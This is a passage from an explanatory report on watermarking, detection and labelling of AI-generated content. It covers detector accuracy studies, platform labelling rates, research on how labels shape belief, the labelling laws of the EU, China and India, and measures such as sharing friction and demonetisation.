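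EBU (2026) reviewed the detectors that technology companies had opened to the public by the summer. SynthID could fail after heavy compression or filtering, and it missed a Google AI image when someone photographed the image on a screen. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before reposting a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

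Each company's detector mainly recognises content made with its own products. OpenAI now embeds SynthID in its output too, but its detector checks only OpenAI's still images and audio. A fact-checker with a clip of unknown origin may have to try several tools, and the clip could still be AI-made even if none finds a mark.

In text, the mark has to be in the choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division before each word. The generator leans slightly towards green words, whereas ordinary writing uses them about half the time. Software with the key counts the green words, g, in a text of T words and calculates

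**z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)**

This is how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. Suppose the generator picks green words 65% of the time.

| Text | Words | Green words | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| Same article, partly reworded | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| Short post | 20 | 13 | 1.3 | About 1 in 8 |

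A text watermark can identify a long article as AI-made, but not a one-sentence rumour, and a partial rewrite can remove much of the watermark. Text marking is still about to become common. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

Open models, which people can run on their own computers, are the largest gap in watermarking. The original code for the image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark, but users could turn it off by deleting a few lines. Watermarks will therefore identify material from people who use mainstream tools and don't mind the mark, but a careful propagandist can choose a tool that adds none.

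### Detection software

Detection software searches for statistical traces that generators leave behind, so it doesn't need a mark. Nvidia's new video detector, for example, scores each frame and then the whole clip.

*These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, March 2026) reported more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools caught simple fakes, such as a generated picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT did not identify that picture as one it had generated. The tools did better on real images than on fake ones. Most missed alterations to real photographs, including one of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. Such fakes are especially useful for propaganda because most of the picture is genuine.

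Text detectors have become very accurate on ordinary AI writing. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages by 99 human authors and on AI text. According to The Decoder, all three were almost flawless on text from simple prompts. When a model imitated a specific author's style, up to one in five AI passages went undetected, and results were worst on scientific writing. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing, so people who use those methods might evade detection more often.

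Other products are much worse. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) describes three that labelled authentic text as AI-made and then offered to fix it for money. One rated a human-written report on the US-Iran war "88% AI content".

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if AI-made items are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In a fact-checker's queue of 1,000 pictures, 250 of them AI-made, it would flag 225 correctly and about 38 wrongly. Among 1,000 ordinary uploads to a platform, 20 of them AI-made, it would flag 18 correctly and 49 wrongly. A detector's result is therefore reasonable evidence for a checker who already has grounds for suspicion, but platforms shouldn't rely on detectors alone to label everything.

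### How often viewers see a label

Some labels depend on the uploader's honesty and others on the platform's checks. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that TikTok and YouTube let creators declare AI-made material when they upload it, while Meta automatically adds an "AI Info" label if it detects certain signals. A creator's declaration disappears as soon as someone else reposts the file, as happened to a video of Susan Dell dancing.

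Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI-made content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI-made images or video on five platforms. It reports that 169 (33%) were labeled correctly, and that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI generators.

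| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, according to Indicator, and Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently. The test was easy because all three generators belong to companies that have promised to mark their output. Platforms would presumably label falsehoods from open models less often.

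### What labels do to belief

The best-known evidence that partial labelling can backfire comes from an experiment on fact-check tags, not AI labels. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines had warning tags, participants believed those headlines less, but they believed the untagged false headlines more than people who saw no tags did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. In a second experiment, on sharing, the effect vanished when they also put "verified" tags on some of the true headlines, since a missing tag no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

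It is partly rational to infer that an unlabelled picture is real. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made. If the platform labels 67% of them, 99 of the 799 unlabelled pictures are AI-made (12%), so a missing label is useful evidence that a picture is real. If it labels 14%, as Instagram did, 258 of the 958 unlabelled pictures are AI-made (27%), which is close to the 30% in the whole feed. Viewers make a mistake when they assume that a platform labels more of its AI-made pictures than it does.

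AI labels appear to have the same side effect. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI-made images lowered belief in both the false and the true claims they accompanied. They also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabeled, human-made images. A propagandist could exploit this by using an old photograph.

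In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar loss of trust in true material. They showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered accuracy ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision, which suggests that a more precise label would harm honest publishers less.

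Labels may also leave arguments as persuasive as before. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Nearly everyone believed the label naming the author as an AI or a human expert, but it made no significant difference to how much the messages changed their opinions. People can judge an argument on its content, but they need to know where a photograph came from to decide whether it is evidence.

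These were all survey experiments in which participants could hardly miss the labels. Labels may have less effect in a fast-moving feed because people overlook them.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union, China and India now all require labels, but they place the main burden on different people.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made content that would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor has taken responsibility for it. Fines can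 reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An amending European Union regulation gave companies whose systems were already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks.

The Act doesn't require private individuals to label deepfakes that they make and post for no gain. Article 50 also doesn't cover platforms that merely pass on other people's content. In the draft guidelines, the Commission only encourages these platforms to preserve marks, according to the law firm Covington. But the Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce the risks they create.

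Under China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, AI services must add visible labels and hidden marks in the file's metadata, users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for it. If a platform finds a hidden mark, it labels the item as AI-made. If it has only the user's declaration, it labels the item as possibly AI-made, and if it finds only traces of AI generation, it labels the item as suspected. Using three labels instead of one shows viewers how strong the evidence is. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge the marks, but a service may supply a copy without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it.

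India puts most of the burden on platforms. The government issued amendments to its internet rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The amendments cover audio and visual material that AI has made or altered to look real. According to BestMediaInfo, large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic before publishing it, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic posts prominently.

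| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Machine-readable marks | Visible labels and hidden marks | Labels, with traceable metadata where feasible |
| People who post | Professionals label deepfakes and some text | Everyone declares AI content | Users of large platforms declare AI content |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 for others' content | Check and label | Check and label |

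### Early compliance

Enforcement has started slowly. On 2 August California also began requiring large AI providers to offer a free public detector for their own output. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then examined 13 large providers and found that seven seemed to have none. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own tool, Indicator reports.

More than 180 organisations have signed the voluntary EU code of practice on how to comply with the AI Act's transparency requirements, but only 82 signed the part that commits them to building a detector, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems on the largest platforms and those whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise the rest.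 The first national authority to start work, Poland's, opened on 28 October, and common technical standards are still unfinished, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). India's government said it would give platforms time to install labelling technology before strictly enforcing its rules, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*.

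Indicator's tests all took place before the EU's December deadline, so they can't show whether it has helped. A further California law, due to require large platforms to display provenance data from January 2027, may matter more to viewers.

### Slowing posts and cutting income

A platform can also slow sharing without knowing what a post contains. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter prompted users who pressed "retweet" to add a comment. It reported that plain retweets fell by 23% and retweets with comments rose by 26%, for an overall drop of 20%. If sharing of false posts fell as much as sharing of other posts, the prompt reduced their spread by about ten times as much as notes do at 10% coverage, because it affected every post from the first minute. But it also slowed true posts, and many of the added comments were a single word. Twitter dropped the prompt that December.

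Friction also works in private messages, where nobody can attach a note. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and said that forwards of these messages fell by 70%.

Limits on new accounts burden established users less. X already applies this principle to AI note writers. A platform could similarly cap how often a new account's posts appear in strangers' feeds. This would fit evidence from Drolsbach and colleagues that AI-made misleading posts tend to come from smaller accounts. The cap would be less effective against operations such as Storm-1516, which can prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones.

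Withholding income from a post's creator can work even when a correction arrives late. Since October 2023, X has denied creators a share of advertising revenue on posts with a visible Community Note. A note that appears after 15 hours can limit only later sharing, but it can cancel payment for the whole post.

Cancelling payment for posts that get a note is still a weak deterrent if few false posts get one. Suppose a creator publishes 100 false posts that would each earn $10, and 10% get a note. The creator loses $100 and keeps $900. If a third note ended all payments, the creator could expect to publish about 30 posts and keep $270 before the income stopped. Suspending accounts from payment is therefore a much stronger penalty than cancelling payment post by post, though it also makes a wrong note more harmful.

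Platforms sometimes act against whole channels. After Indicator reported on AI-made YouTube videos of fake court cases, YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money, according to Indicator's *AI labels*. Such penalties affect people who publish falsehoods for profit, but a state that pays for propaganda does not depend on advertising income.

### Objections on speech and error

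Critics worry most about rules that lead to removal. India now gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order, and two hours for complaints about nudity or impersonation. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that platforms may meet such deadlines with automated systems, which could remove parody, satire and political commentary. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and data on how posts spread on X support them. But the need to act fast is not in itself a reason to remove posts. Platforms can label a post or limit resharing just as quickly, and they can reverse either step without having silenced anyone.

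Labels also burden lawful speech, particularly satire, because a prominent warning can spoil the joke. Indian officials dropped a draft rule that the label must cover 10% of the picture and now require only that it be prominent. The EU asks makers of evidently satirical or artistic deepfakes to disclose them in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A propagandist could still claim that a fake was a joke, but the exemption applies only if the satire is evident.

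Wrong labels can damage honest people. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is not an accusation, but it gives viewers less information. A better way to reduce errors is to base automatic labels on watermarks and signed records, which seldom appear in real photographs by accident, and to use detection software only to choose items for human review.

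Dismissing a real picture as AI-made can be just as harmful as believing a fake. At the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, some people dismissed a picture of a charred body as AI-made, and experts concluded that it was probably real too late to stop the doubts. As labels become more familiar, people may also start to treat a missing record of origin as proof that a picture is fake. Most cameras and phones in use don't digitally sign their pictures, so for years a missing record will be weak evidence either way.

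Traceable marks could also expose dissidents and others who have reason to stay anonymous. India's rules call for permanent metadata or unique identifiers where feasible, and an identifier that a company can connect to an account could lead the authorities to the person who made a video. Supporters of provenance records can reply that a record naming only the generator is enough for an AI label.
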